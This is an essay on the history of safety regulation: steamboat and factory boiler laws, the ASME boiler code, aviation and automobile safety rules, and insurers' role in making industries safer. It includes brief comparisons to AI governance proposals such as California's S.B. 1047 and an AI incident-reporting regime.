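The government thought the act had obviously reduced deaths. The Treasury reported 1,571 deaths in the five years before the act and 315 on the western rivers in the five years after it. Mashaw warns that the first figure came from newspapers and the second from inspectors, and that in the late 1850s newspapers reported nearly twice as many deaths as inspectors did. Halving the first figure to correct for this still leaves a fall of about 60%.

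No death count from the period is very reliable. For the first seven or eight months of 1852, *The New Steamboat Law*, a supporter's letter in Scientific American, claimed more than 500 deaths on the Mississippi and its tributaries, while *Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopaedia entry, puts the toll from just seven boiler explosions above 700. Data used by Langlois and colleagues, compiled by checking newspapers and official reports against directories of lost ships, imply about 240 deaths from explosions on the western rivers in the whole year.

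Their data are more useful because they also account for the enormous growth in traffic. The table averages their yearly rates but leaves out 1838, the year the *Moselle* exploded.

| Western rivers | Explosions per 100 million person-miles | Deaths from explosions per 100 million person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–37, no federal law | 3.5 | 27 |
| 1839–52, first law | 0.9 | 9 |
| 1853–60, second law | 0.2 | 3 |

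Travel was already getting safer before the 1838 and 1852 laws, so they may not explain all of the apparent two-thirds drop in deaths after each. When Langlois and colleagues allowed for that trend, and for the age and crowding of the boats, they found no detectable effect from the 1838 law. Their estimate for the 1852 law implies about 65% fewer explosions per person-mile than the trend alone would have produced. To check whether other years would give a similar result, they also tested 1848 and 1850 and found no effect. The gap between actual explosions and the trend narrowed over time, so the 1852 law seems to have brought forward some improvements that would have come anyway.

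The estimate cannot fully separate the law's effect from that of new equipment, because the two arrived so close together and the data cover only eight years after the law. Around 1850 many boats acquired separate pumps that kept feeding the boiler at the dock, glass gauges that showed the water level, and stronger boiler ends of wrought iron.

Still, the results complicate the best-known history of the subject, *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966) by John G. Burke (not the Commissioner of Patents). In Burke's account, unregulated steamboats failed so badly that Americans overcame their hostility to federal interference in private business. Langlois and colleagues reply that the unregulated system was steadily improving, and that riding a steamboat was very roughly as dangerous as driving a car was for much of the twentieth century. Mashaw doubts that Americans were so hostile,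 at least on constitutional grounds, because hardly anyone in Congress questioned its power to pass either law. Burke seems right that spectacular accidents moved Congress to act, but they were a poor guide to whether the danger was growing.

### The *Sultana* and the law of 1871

The worst explosion happened while the stronger law was in force. On 27 April 1865 the *Sultana* blew up near Memphis with more than 2,400 people on board, mostly Union soldiers returning from Confederate prison camps. Estimates of the dead range from about 1,500 to more than 1,700. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (Lindsey, 2026) describes gross overcrowding, corruption in the contracts for transporting troops, and a boiler that the crew had patched instead of repairing properly. The rules on boilers were adequate, but nobody had enforced them.

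Congress took almost six years to respond. The act of 1871 put the inspectors under a single national head, extended licensing to captains and mates, and let inspectors limit the number of passengers. Its effect on deaths is harder to judge because Langlois and colleagues' data series stops in 1860. The arrangement lasted, and the Coast Guard still traces its marine safety work to it.

Lindsey applies this history to artificial intelligence, and in particular to S.B. 1047, a California bill on the largest AI models. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024. Lindsey thinks it repeated the mistake of 1838 by leaving crucial technical details for later. Lindsey wants AI laws to be technically precise, to create a central expert agency, and to cover how people use the technology as well as how companies build it.

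The steamboat record supports the last two recommendations better than the first. Some of the most precise provisions of the 1838 law were its worst. One ordered crews to open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped, which may have set off some explosions. Another required iron rods or chains in the steering gear, which made boats so hard to handle that Congress repealed it in 1843. The technical rules of 1852 were still cruder than those France had used since 1823. Mashaw attributes the improvement to how Congress organised the work, with permanent inspectors who could refuse a licence and a board that could fill gaps in the statute as it learned. S.B. 1047 would have left its details to a state agency and a specialist board, which is closer to the arrangement of 1852 than to that of 1838, when there was nobody to fill in the details.

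### Factory boilers in Britain

The steamboat acts did not cover boilers on land, and neither did Britain's early laws on passenger ships and railways. *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* (Bartrip, 1980) gives 209 recorded deaths from stationary boilers in the 1840s, 486 in the 1850s and 710 in the 1860s. The early figures are probably too low, but between 1840 and 1869 deaths grew faster than the use of steam power.

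The courts did little to control boiler explosions. An injured worker usually could not afford to sue, and would lose if a fellow worker had caused the accident. Coroners' juries, which rarely included anyone who understood boilers, almost always returned a verdict of accidental death. A boiler-maker told a parliamentary committee that "nobody seems to suffer very much" except the people hurt in the explosion.

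In January 1855 the engineer William Fairbairn and 271 steam users founded an association in Manchester to inspect one another's boilers. Members paid £2 to join and 30 shillings a year for each boiler, and received regular visits and written reports. Fairbairn wanted both to prevent explosions and to remove "any pretence for Government inspection".

The association offered advice without insurance, and some factory owners would not pay for that. In 1859 a rival company began selling the two together. The association objected that insured owners would grow careless, but it lost so much business that in 1864 it offered a financial guarantee of its own. Many customers bought a nominal policy, perhaps for £100, mainly as a cheap way to get an engineer to inspect the boiler.

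Private inspectors seem to have been good at the job, but few owners used them. In 1870 they covered fewer than 20,000 of Britain's boilers, of which there were at least 100,000. Their customers may well have been the more careful owners already. If an inspector found a dangerous boiler, the company could only refuse to renew the policy. The chairman of one insurer knew of owners who had gone on using such boilers, sometimes with disastrous results.

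The inspection companies also helped to keep the state out of boiler safety. They lobbied against a bill for compulsory inspection in 1869, and Parliament dropped it without a debate. A committee with a chairman from the Manchester association then studied the question and rejected compulsory inspection. An act of 1882 provided only for official inquiries after explosions. Yet deaths had already begun to fall, from 71 a year in the 1860s to 33 a year in 1881–85, although industry was using far more boilers. On the definition used here, Britain had not reached closure, because no law required owners to prevent explosions.

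### Hartford and the boiler code

The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company brought the English model to the United States in 1866, a year after the *Sultana*. Fitch (1916) reports in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, a paper for the insurance industry, that in the early years an owner with two boilers might buy $4,000 of cover for $40 a year. Boiler insurers spent about half of their premiums on inspection, because skimping on it risked higher claims. Between 1906 and 1915 Hartford's magazine recorded nearly 1.7 million defects found by inspectors, about 184,000 of them dangerous.

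Some public authorities used these private inspections instead of carrying out their own. Philadelphia's chief inspector had to accept certificates from an authorised insurer. After a boiler with such a certificate exploded and killed a child, a federal court held in *Bradley and Wife v. Hartford Steam-Boiler Inspection & Ins. Co.* (1883) that the insurer could be liable if the parents proved its inspection was negligent. The ruling gave the insurer a reason to be careful even when its policy covered only a small loss.

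Even so, Hartford counted 365 boiler explosions in the United States in 1897. On 20 March 1905 a boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. According to Fitch, the explosion and the fire that followed killed 58 people and injured 117 others. In 1907 Massachusetts set up a board to write binding rules for building and inspecting boilers.

Manufacturers had wanted common rules before Brockton. In 1903, Meier reported in *Revision of Boiler Laws of United States Steamboat Inspection Service* that a committee of boiler-makers had asked the federal steamboat inspectors to revise their rules completely, as part of a campaign for a uniform specification. State rules made the problem more urgent, because a boiler built for one state might be illegal in the next. In 1911, as president of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Meier appointed a committee to write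 a model code. The society adopted the code in 1914 and published it in 1915.

The society could not make anyone follow the code, so the code's force came from state laws and insurance contracts. A bill in the Maine Legislature, for example, required the state's boiler board to write rules that matched the engineers' code "as nearly as practicable", including later amendments. Legislators did not have to understand the technical details of boilers, and the board could keep up with new technology without a new statute. Changes that raised the standard for new boilers took effect only after six months, which gave manufacturers time to adjust.

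Insurance put pressure on the same owners from another side. An insurer could refuse to cover a boiler that did not meet the code, and its inspectors could use the code as their checklist. Where a state also accepted their certificates, as Philadelphia had done, one visit could satisfy both the insurer and the law. A manufacturer that ignored the code would have trouble selling boilers in states that had adopted it, and its customers elsewhere would have trouble insuring them. (Whether insurers generally make an industry safer is a separate question, since here they had an unusually cheap and reliable test to apply.)

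### What made boilers safer?

Other engines eventually replaced many steam boilers, but too late to explain the early improvement. British deaths fell while the number of boilers was rising, and in 1916 Fitch still saw no serious effect from electricity on the boiler insurance business.

Better materials and design have a stronger claim to the credit, especially in Britain. From 1865 makers began replacing wrought iron with mild steel, which is stronger, and in the 1870s they began drilling rivet holes and riveting by machine. Bartrip thinks steel may have been the most important technical change, though he also mentions private inspection, better medical care, more careful managers and workers, and the Employers' Liability Act of 1880. He does not try to measure how much each contributed. Deaths in Britain more than halved without compulsory inspection, so it cannot have been necessary for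 a large improvement.

Insurers probably prevented many explosions, because their inspectors found many dangerous defects. But nobody knows how many of the defective boilers would have exploded, and the defect counts come from an industry that was selling inspections. Inspection was also voluntary, so owners who did not care about safety could decline to buy it.

The best evidence that regulation worked comes from steamboats, where traffic figures allow a fair comparison and a weak law came before a strong one. There is more limited evidence from locomotives. According to Fitch, their owners mostly did without boiler insurance, and explosions fell noticeably after a federal commission began approving the design, construction and inspection of their boilers. He had only a year or two of figures, but because he worked in insurance, he had little reason to exaggerate the government's success.

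Regulation and engineering also affected each other. The 1852 act required steam gauges, which sped up their adoption, and inventors took out about 30 patents for them between 1850 and 1860, compared with almost none before. By 1855, the Treasury had also introduced a patented safety guard on hundreds of steamboats, but it apparently did not work well (Bernhardt 2008, *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*).

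## Why did aviation get safety rules so much sooner than the car?

The aircraft industry of the 1920s asked for federal regulation because it was struggling to attract customers. Car makers already had millions of customers and saw no need for regulation. American boiler-makers also had a product that sold well, but they wanted uniform rules for it.

In the spring of 1926, Herbert Hoover, the Secretary of Commerce, dealt with the safety of both cars and aircraft. In March he opened a conference on road safety in Washington, after a year in which traffic accidents had killed 23,900 people and injured about 600,000. According to the report of the National Conference on Street and Highway Safety (1926), he told nearly 1,000 delegates that the states would have to solve the problem together, without the federal government. The delegates wanted states to license drivers, punish reckless ones and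 fine pedestrians who broke the rules. They only "urged" manufacturers to keep improving brakes, headlights and pedals. Two months later President Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act, which required Hoover's department to license pilots, certify aircraft and investigate crashes. Cars had no federal safety standards until Congress passed a law in 1966, when about 50,000 people a year were dying on American roads.

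### Why the aviation industry asked for regulation

After the First World War, almost anyone in the United States could buy a surplus military plane and sell rides in it. Insurers tried covering this business and took heavy losses. *Aircraft Insurance*, a 1928 paper by Sweeney, reports loss ratios as high as 200% between 1919 and 1921, or two dollars in claims for every dollar of premium. Insurers also could not check who was flying. Pilots exaggerated their hours in the air and left out their accidents, according to *Safety Takes Flight*, a history published by the testing company Underwriters' Laboratories.

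In 1921 a group of insurers agreed to cover a plane only if Underwriters' Laboratories had registered it. Underwriters' Laboratories also checked pilots' health and references, and tested planes for a further certificate of airworthiness. The United States had roughly 1,200 civilian pilots at the time, but in four years the company registered only 47 of them, along with 44 planes, and certified 11 planes as airworthy. Pilots who did without insurance could ignore the scheme, as many British factory owners had ignored the boiler inspectors.

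Airlines had another reason to want federal rules. The Kelly Act of 1925 let the Post Office pay private companies to carry mail by air, which attracted large investors. Downs, in *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*, thinks this made some kind of federal regulation inevitable. The new airlines hoped to carry passengers too, but the public distrusted flying, the country had hardly any airports or marked routes, and operators had no liability insurance. The Air Commerce Act offered them navigation beacons as well as licences, so regulation came with a subsidy. Hoover called aviation "the only industry that favors it be regulated by the government", which was an exaggeration, since steamboat owners had also wanted regulation.

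Although the industry supported them, several bills failed, partly because some members of Congress thought the federal government should not regulate flights within a single state. In 1925 Coolidge asked an old friend, the banker Dwight Morrow, to chair a board on aviation. The board heard 99 witnesses and, in little more than a month, proposed a moderate plan that few people opposed. William MacCracken, a Chicago lawyer and former wartime flying instructor, wrote much of the House bill and then took charge of enforcing the law. *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, a profile by today's regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, describes his first regulations, issued on 31 December 1926. They required licences for aircraft, pilots and mechanics engaged in interstate commerce, and set a $500 fine for anyone who failed to apply.

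By 1928 new groups of insurers were competing for the business, and premiums were falling. Sweeney thought the licences gave underwriters some basis for judging risk, though they still wanted to know what a pilot had flown. Aircraft were also getting better, so the licences do not fully explain the fall in premiums.

Licensing took effect in 1927, only about eight years after civilian flying became common. It addressed unfit planes and unqualified pilots, but it did not give anyone full control over where planes flew.

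### How crashes turn into rules

The 1926 Act put one department in charge of both running the airways and investigating crashes. The conflict of interest became obvious in 1935, when an airliner crashed in Missouri and killed Senator Bronson Cutting. The department's investigators blamed the airline, but a Senate committee under Royal Copeland blamed the department's own navigation aids. In 1938 Congress gave crash investigations to an independent board.

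That board lasted only two years. Its work passed to the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1940 and then to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which Congress set up in 1967 and separated completely from the Department of Transportation in 1975, according to the NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*.

After a plane crash, the NTSB's investigators examine the wreckage, flight recorders and maintenance records, interview witnesses and determine a probable cause. They then send recommendations to whoever can act on them, usually the FAA. The board has no authority to regulate, as TR News notes, but the FAA must reply, and both the recommendation and the reply are public. Federal law also keeps the board's conclusions about cause out of damages suits, which partly addresses Lupo's concern that disputes over fault distort the information investigators get.

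AIN's *NTSB Marks 50th Anniversary* (2017) counts more than 14,500 recommendations in the board's first five decades, over 80% of which led to favourable action. Many were probably minor, so the figure is weak evidence of how many deaths the board prevented. Some were clearly important, such as the call for devices that warn pilots of nearby planes. Congress required the devices on airliners after a 1986 collision over Cerritos, California.

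The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates about 1,600 aviation accidents and incidents in an average year, and 22 highway crashes. Police officers investigate most fatal car crashes, largely to decide whether a driver broke the law. They rarely ask how the manufacturer could have designed the car differently.

*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) makes a proposal for artificial intelligence that borrows from aviation. A developer would report a serious incident within 24 hours, and a government agency would find the cause and order improvements across the industry. In American aviation, the NTSB finds the cause and the FAA orders the improvements. An agency that did both would be in an awkward position when investigating an incident that its own rules had helped to cause, as the Commerce Department was in 1935.

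### The Grand Canyon collision

On 30 June 1956 a TWA Super Constellation and a United Airlines DC-7 collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. Both had left Los Angeles that morning and were flying outside controlled airspace, where pilots had to see and avoid each other. The pilots were licensed, the aircraft were certified, and both crews had more or less followed the rules. A controller knew that the crews expected to cross the same line at the same altitude and at about the same time, but he had no duty to warn them.

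An official review had warned about mid-air collisions six months before the 1956 Grand Canyon crash. After the crash, Congress spent more on radar and air traffic control, but civil and military authorities still ran their traffic separately. In April 1958 an Air Force jet hit a United airliner near Las Vegas, killing 49 people, and in May another military jet hit an airliner over Maryland. The Senate then passed the Federal Aviation Act five days after its introduction, and President Eisenhower signed it in August. The act created a single agency to manage the airspace for both civil and military aircraft.

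The Grand Canyon collision, which popular accounts usually credit for the 1958 Act, put the problem on the agenda, but the law passed two years later, after two more collisions. That fits the research DeLeo and colleagues cite, in which experience accumulates over several disasters.

### Blaming the driver

Safety campaigners often said that the trouble with cars was "the nut behind the wheel". Hoover, in *Uniform Traffic Rules for United States Highways Is Great Need*, blamed "reckless automobile driving" for the deaths. But his conference's committee on causes admitted that it could not say how much human and mechanical factors contributed to accidents, and asked for a large research programme. The delegates recommended harsher enforcement without waiting for the results.

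Drivers cause most car crashes. In a federal survey published in 2008, driver error or road conditions accounted for about 95% of them. But Sweeney estimated that pilots caused perhaps half of all air accidents, and nobody treated that as a reason not to inspect planes.

Blaming drivers also suited the manufacturers. *A Moment in Time* (Weingroff, 2021) describes how they spent decades supporting better roads and driver training while making cars bigger and faster. When Ford advertised a set of safety features in 1956, the model sold badly, and the industry concluded that safety did not sell cars.

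The courts had made car makers liable for shoddy work quite early. Before 1916, an injured buyer could usually sue only the dealer, because the buyer had no contract with the manufacturer. New York's highest court had used similar reasoning in 1873 to protect the maker of an exploding boiler from the neighbours whose property it wrecked. The law changed after a wooden wheel collapsed on Donald MacPherson's Buick and threw him out. Buick had bought the wheel from a supplier and had not inspected it properly. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Company* (1916), Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that if a product would foreseeably endanger people when carelessly made, its maker owed a duty of care to those who used it, even without a contract. Other states gradually adopted the rule.

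For half a century after *MacPherson*, a car maker could be liable for a defective part, such as a wheel that broke, but faced little risk of liability for a dangerous design, such as a steering column that could go through a driver's chest in a collision. As late as 1966, a federal appeals court held in *Evans v. General Motors* that manufacturers had no duty to make cars safe to crash in, because collisions were not part of a car's intended purpose. Another appeals court rejected that argument in 1968, two years after Congress had acted.

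### What crash researchers found

Much of the evidence that cars could be safer came from people who worked on aircraft. Hugh DeHaven survived a plane crash while training as a military pilot in the First World War. He later studied people who survived falls from great heights, and concluded that their survival depended on how gradually they stopped and what they hit. At Cornell University he applied this finding first to planes and then, from the early 1950s, to cars.

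The average deceleration in a crash is v²/2d, where v is the speed and d the distance over which the body stops. A driver who hits a steel dashboard at 30 miles per hour and stops within 5 centimetres experiences about 180 times the force of gravity. If a seat belt and a crumpling bonnet spread the stop over 50 centimetres, the figure falls to about 18. John Stapp, an Air Force doctor, rode a rocket sled and survived more than twice that. The Cornell group also found that people thrown out of a car were much more likely to die than those who stayed inside, so better door locks could save lives.

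This research did not require finding out who had caused the crash, because a softer dashboard would help drunk drivers, careful drivers and their passengers.

### Nader, General Motors and the law of 1966

Ralph Nader, a young lawyer who had been consulting for the Department of Labor, made the argument famous with his book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, published in November 1965. It attacked the Chevrolet Corvair, a General Motors car that he said was prone to skid and roll over, and safety organisations that relied on the car and insurance industries for money. Nader told a Senate subcommittee in February 1966 that the country needed "remedial engineering rather than reprimand".

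General Motors had hired private detectives to find something discreditable about Ralph Nader. They asked his friends and relatives why he was unmarried and whether he was anti-Semitic. When two of them followed him into a Senate office building, a guard became suspicious. According to Weingroff, the subcommittee's chief counsel immediately told its chairman, "I think a strong auto safety bill has been passed". On 22 March the president of General Motors apologised at a televised hearing, and Nader's book became a best-seller. Nader sued General Motors, and discovery produced a secret recording in which the company's lawyer said it wanted "to shut him up". General Motors settled for $425,000, which Nader promised to spend on monitoring the company.

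The scandal strengthened the law but did not start the process. President Johnson had sent Congress his proposals on 2 March, a week before the company admitted to the investigation. The Senate passed the vehicle bill by 76 votes to 0, and the House by 317 to 0. Congress could also draw on existing standards, because the government had recently begun setting them for the cars it bought. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act ordered a new agency, now the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to base its first rules on existing standards and issue them by January 1967. The rules took effect in 1968, which is a reasonable date for when regulation caught up with the car, 42 years after Hoover's conference counted road deaths.

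### From rules to recalls

Congress wanted the agency to force manufacturers to invent safer cars, but this mostly failed. *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, by Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst, reports that the agency lost six of the ten lawsuits over its rules between 1968 and 1978. Judges wanted evidence that a new device would work in real traffic. The agency could seldom provide it, because manufacturers could sue before anyone had tried to comply.

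The agency had the most trouble with Standard 208. It wanted cars to have "passive restraints", such as airbags or automatic belts, which protect people who take no precautions. In 1972 a court threw out most of the rule because of a flaw in the crash test, but left manufacturers the alternative of fitting a device that stopped the engine from starting until people in the front had buckled up. Manufacturers fitted it to their 1974 models, and drivers hated it. Some safety advocates thought it might save 10,000 lives a year, but Congress banned it, along with any belt buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds.

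Recalls were much easier. Judges let the agency treat a part as defective if it failed often enough, even without an accident or a known cause, and Congress made manufacturers pay for the repairs. Recalls rose from about 15 million vehicles in 1966–70 to over 39 million in 1976–80. Yet vehicle failure accounted for only 2.4% of crashes in the 2008 survey, and some of those failures came from poor maintenance. Mashaw and Harfst doubt that recalls have done much for safety, though they mention one statistical study in which a recall cut accidents in the affected model by about a tenth.

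Insurers saved the airbag by going to court. The agency had issued a new passive restraint rule in 1977, but the Reagan administration cancelled it in 1981, before it took effect, on the grounds that manufacturers would install automatic belts that people could detach. State Farm and other car insurers, which stood to pay for the injuries, sued. In its 1983 decision, the Supreme Court wrote that the industry had "waged the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag". The Court held unanimously that the agency had acted arbitrarily, because it had never considered requiring airbags alone.

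The Court sent the matter back to the agency without ordering airbags. In 1984 the Department of Transportation restored the rule but promised to drop it if states with two-thirds of the population required seat belt use. Many states passed belt laws, but not enough to cancel the rule. In 1991 Congress required airbags in all new cars from the 1998 model year. The belt laws were probably the more valuable result, since NHTSA has found that they produced the largest gains in lives saved.

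Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, disputes that the agency retreated. He told a Senate subcommittee in 2013 that it had kept issuing many rules, and that recalls had not risen after its defeats in court. By his own count, though, final rule documents fell from 49 a year in 1967–76 to 19 a year in the next decade. Mashaw and Harfst reply that most later rules did little, or required equipment that manufacturers were already fitting. Their argument is stronger, because counting rules gives a trivial amendment the same weight as an airbag requirement. In 2002 the agency had 43 active standards for cars and light trucks and could connect only ten of them with lives saved.

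### Did the rules save lives?

Flying was extremely dangerous at first. In 1930 American airlines killed more than 20 passengers for every 100 million passenger-miles. The rate fell to about three by 1940 and below one by the mid-1950s. Between February 2009 and January 2025, accidents on American airlines killed two passengers (the two Boeing 737 MAX disasters involved foreign airlines). Then an airliner and an Army helicopter collided over Washington, killing 67 people, the kind of accident the 1958 Act was meant to prevent. Jet engines, radar and better forecasts also made flying safer, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from regulation.

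Road deaths of all kinds fell from about 24 per 100 million vehicle-miles in 1921 to 5.5 in 1966 and 1.1 in 2019. The rate fell by roughly 3% a year both before and after the Safety Act. It had been rising slowly in the early 1960s, so the law may have restarted the decline, but it had no obvious effect on the long-term trend.

Deaths among people in cars and light trucks fell from 4.61 per 100 million miles in 1960 to 1.25 in 2002. NHTSA estimated that the rate would still have fallen to 2.18 without any of the vehicle safety technologies it studied. By that estimate, nearly three-quarters of the drop came from other causes, but the technologies made travel in 2002 about 43% less deadly than it would have been.

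Official estimates of the lives saved by vehicle safety standards have grown with each study. Mashaw and Harfst examine a 2004 study, The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015) reports on its successor, and NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* gives the latest estimate. Jensen, writing for the news service FairWarning, describes a much higher estimate by the epidemiologist Leon Robertson.

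| Estimate reported by | Period | Deaths prevented | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mashaw and Harfst | 1960–2002 | 328,551 | Vehicle safety technologies, compulsory or voluntary |
| The Regulatory Review | 1960–2012 | 613,501 | The same, with over half from seat belts |
| NHTSA | 1968–2019 | More than 860,000 | Federal vehicle standards |
| Jensen | 1968–2015 | About 5.8 million | All road safety policies, including drink-driving enforcement |

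The official figures probably overstate what the standards achieved. The 2004 study compared real cars with a hypothetical case in which cars kept their 1960 equipment and nobody wore a seat belt. Yet manufacturers had introduced all 18 of the relevant technologies in passenger cars before the rules required them, and 14 were already in at least half of new cars. Manufacturers may have installed some of them early because they expected the rules, so giving the standards no credit would be just as wrong.

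In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the standards had not reduced total deaths. He reasoned that drivers in safer cars have less to lose by going faster, which puts pedestrians at greater risk. Using figures from 1947 to 1965 on income, alcohol, speed, young drivers and other factors, he predicted how many people would have died after 1965 without regulation. The actual total was about the same, because fewer deaths inside cars were offset by more deaths outside them.

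Robertson objected that Peltzman's figures included vehicles the standards did not cover, notably motorcycles, which were becoming much more popular. In 1984 the economists Robert Crandall and John Graham found some evidence that drivers took more risks, but the effect was smaller than the protection from the equipment. In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav ran a cleaner test, which relied on states having passed seat-belt laws at different times. Belt use reduced deaths among people in cars without a detectable increase in deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, though it saved fewer lives than the government had claimed. Peltzman was right that engineers' estimates ignored behaviour, but later studies have not supported the claim that drivers cancel out the whole benefit.

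### Why the car took forty years longer

Air crashes get more attention than scattered road deaths, though this explains less of the difference than one might expect. That attention helped bring about the 1958 Act, but no major airliner disaster preceded the 1926 Act, which passed when commercial planes carried hardly any passengers.

The aviation industry's own interests better explain why it got federal rules in 1926. Airlines had to persuade people to trust machines they could not judge, and one careless operator's crash frightened away everyone's customers, so careful operators gained from rules that bound the rest. Fatal car crashes seldom put people off buying cars. Aviation was also a small industry that wanted federal help, while the car industry already had federal money for roads, with no conditions on car design. By 1966, roughly one in six American workers had a job connected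 with the car industry.

Blaming drivers probably did the most to prolong the delay for cars. Nobody could hold airline passengers responsible for a crash, but the people killed in a car crash often included the driver, whom the police report might blame. As long as the driver's error seemed a sufficient explanation, people had little reason to examine parts of the car such as the dashboard. Crash research gave them a reason, and Congress passed a safety law within about fifteen years of the first large studies of cars. No single great disaster prompted the law, and the industry had not wanted it, so neither a catastrophe nor the producers' consent can be necessary for safety rules.

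## When do insurers make an industry safer, and when do they withdraw?

Car insurers fought for airbags, and Hartford inspected boilers, to reduce the claims they had to pay. But marine insurers responded to steamboat explosions by refusing to cover them, and an insurer can also profit from a dangerous industry by charging high enough premiums. Scholars disagree about how often insurers prevent harm.

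### The case for insurers as regulators

The law professors Ben-Shahar and Logue argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that private insurers can sometimes regulate safety better than the government. They explain how in a shorter version for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation. Before selling a policy, an insurer makes the customer fill in a long application and may inspect the site. It compares what it learns with claims data that insurers pool through industry bureaus, and charges careful customers less. In later years it adjusts the premium to the customer's own record. It may also advise on training and equipment, write a safety code stricter than the law, pay for research and lobby for new rules. After an accident it investigates, and it can refuse to pay a customer who lied on the application.

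Insurers have two reasons to help their customers prevent losses. Once a customer has paid the year's premium, the insurer keeps whatever it would have paid out for each loss it prevents. And an insurer that finds a cheap precaution can require it, lower the premium and take customers from its rivals.

A regulator often has to set one standard for everyone, but an insurer can offer a discount for a sprinkler and let each owner decide. Owners who can fit one cheaply will do so, and the others will pay the higher premium. Ben-Shahar and Logue compare this pricing to a tax equal to the damage an activity does to other people. They also point out that officials keep their jobs if they misjudge a risk, while an insurer that keeps misjudging risks goes out of business.

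Whether insurance makes a product safer depends partly on which insurer pays for the injuries. If the maker of a dangerous saw is not liable, the victims' health insurers pay, and they don't ask customers what tools they own. If the maker is liable, its own insurer pays, and that insurer will want to know how the maker designs and tests the saw. Ben-Shahar and Logue conclude that strict liability for products works well with insurance because the insurer that pays can influence the product's safety.

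### The critics' reply

Economists have traditionally worried that insurance makes accidents more likely, because people take less care when someone else will pay for the damage. They call this "moral hazard". In 2022 the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued that most of what admirers call regulation by insurers only limits this effect. For example, an insurer that raises a customer's premium after an accident restores an incentive to take care that its own policy had weakened.

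Suppose injuries at a factory cost $100,000 a year on average, and a machine guard costing $20,000 a year would cut that to $60,000. The guard is worth buying because it prevents $40,000 of harm a year. Whether the owner buys it depends on who pays for the injuries.

| The factory owner's position | What the guard saves the owner each year | Does the owner buy it? |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance, pays for every injury | $40,000 | Yes |
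| Insured, same premium as every factory in the trade | Nothing | No |
| Insured, premium reflects 40% of its own record | $16,000 | No |
| Insured, premium fully reflects its own record | $40,000 | Yes |
| No insurance, but courts make it pay for only a quarter of injuries | $10,000 | No |

An owner who already pays for every injury has no more reason to buy the guard after taking out insurance, however well the insurer sets its premiums. Insurance can make the owner more likely to buy it only if the owner was ignoring part of the harm or did not know such guards existed. In the bottom row, the owner was ignoring three-quarters of the harm. A law that made the owner liable for every injury and required insurance would change the decision, provided the premium followed the factory's record closely enough.

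Abraham and Schwarcz also doubt that insurers have much reason to go further. One of their arguments, as summarised in Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), is that after an insurer has spent money making a customer safer, a rival that spent nothing can offer the customer a cheaper policy. An insurer that gives safety advice also risks being sued if the advice is bad, as Hartford was after the Philadelphia boiler explosion.

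Liability insurers can also save money by helping customers avoid paying for harm rather than prevent it. Trout cites research finding that insurers covering discrimination claims mostly coached employers on how not to get sued. Avraham and Porat (2023), in *The Dark Side of Insurance*, go further, arguing that insurers may sometimes act to maintain risks, because without kidnappers or hackers nobody would need insurance against them. That seems much less plausible where insurers compete on price, and other scholars dispute it.

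There is evidence that car insurance can make drivers either less careful or safer. Trout cites a study by Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia that found strong evidence of moral hazard among insured drivers. In another American study, drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount were safer than average to begin with, but became about 30% safer once monitoring began. Both results fit Shavell's point that the effect of insurance depends on what the insurer can observe.

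### Fire insurers and electrical goods

Long before electric light, fire insurers in eighteenth-century Philadelphia encouraged owners to build in brick and helped improve firefighting equipment (Trout 2026, *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*). A brick house also protects the house next door, which gives an insurer covering most of the street a financial reason to promote brick that individual owners lack.

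Electricity was a harder problem for insurers because underwriters could not tell whether a wire's insulation would catch fire. In 1893 insurers sent William Merrill, a young electrical engineer, to inspect the wiring at the World's Columbian Exposition in Chicago. The next year, with their support, he opened a small laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories. Its engineers heated and overloaded samples of products and published standards for what the products had to withstand. Manufacturers could eventually put the laboratory's label on products that passed, so underwriters, builders and city inspectors only had to look for the label.

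Insurers could therefore require safe equipment without understanding how it worked, much as the states did when they adopted the engineers' boiler code. According to Ben-Shahar and Logue, builders, firefighters, courts and lawmakers came to accept many of the insurance industry's fire standards as the best current practice. It is hard to say how many fires the standards prevented, because electric light was also replacing candles and gas lamps, which had caused fires too.

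The same laboratory failed when it tried to register pilots in the 1920s. Inspectors can learn a great deal about thousands of identical factory-made switches by testing a few, but every pilot is different and may later fly worse. Pilots could also ignore the insurers, whereas property owners who wanted a mortgage usually needed fire cover because lenders required it.

### Workers' compensation

Before about 1911, an injured American worker usually had to prove that the employer had been careless. As in Britain, the worker could lose the case if a fellow worker had caused the accident. State workers' compensation laws replaced most of these lawsuits. Employers had to pay fixed benefits for injuries at work, whoever was at fault, and in return workers gave up the right to sue for more. States generally required employers to insure these benefits through a private company or a state fund, unless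 they were large enough to pay claims themselves.

This made employers pay for many injuries they had previously ignored, as in the bottom row of the table. Insurers also had many accidents to count. They grouped employers by trade, then used experience rating to adjust each larger firm's premium to its own record.

Trout credits insurers' inspectors and safety engineers with helping to halve injury rates between 1926 and 1945. The decline is weak evidence that insurers made work safer, because the period began about fifteen years after the first of these laws and included the Depression, the growth of unions, new machinery and a world war.

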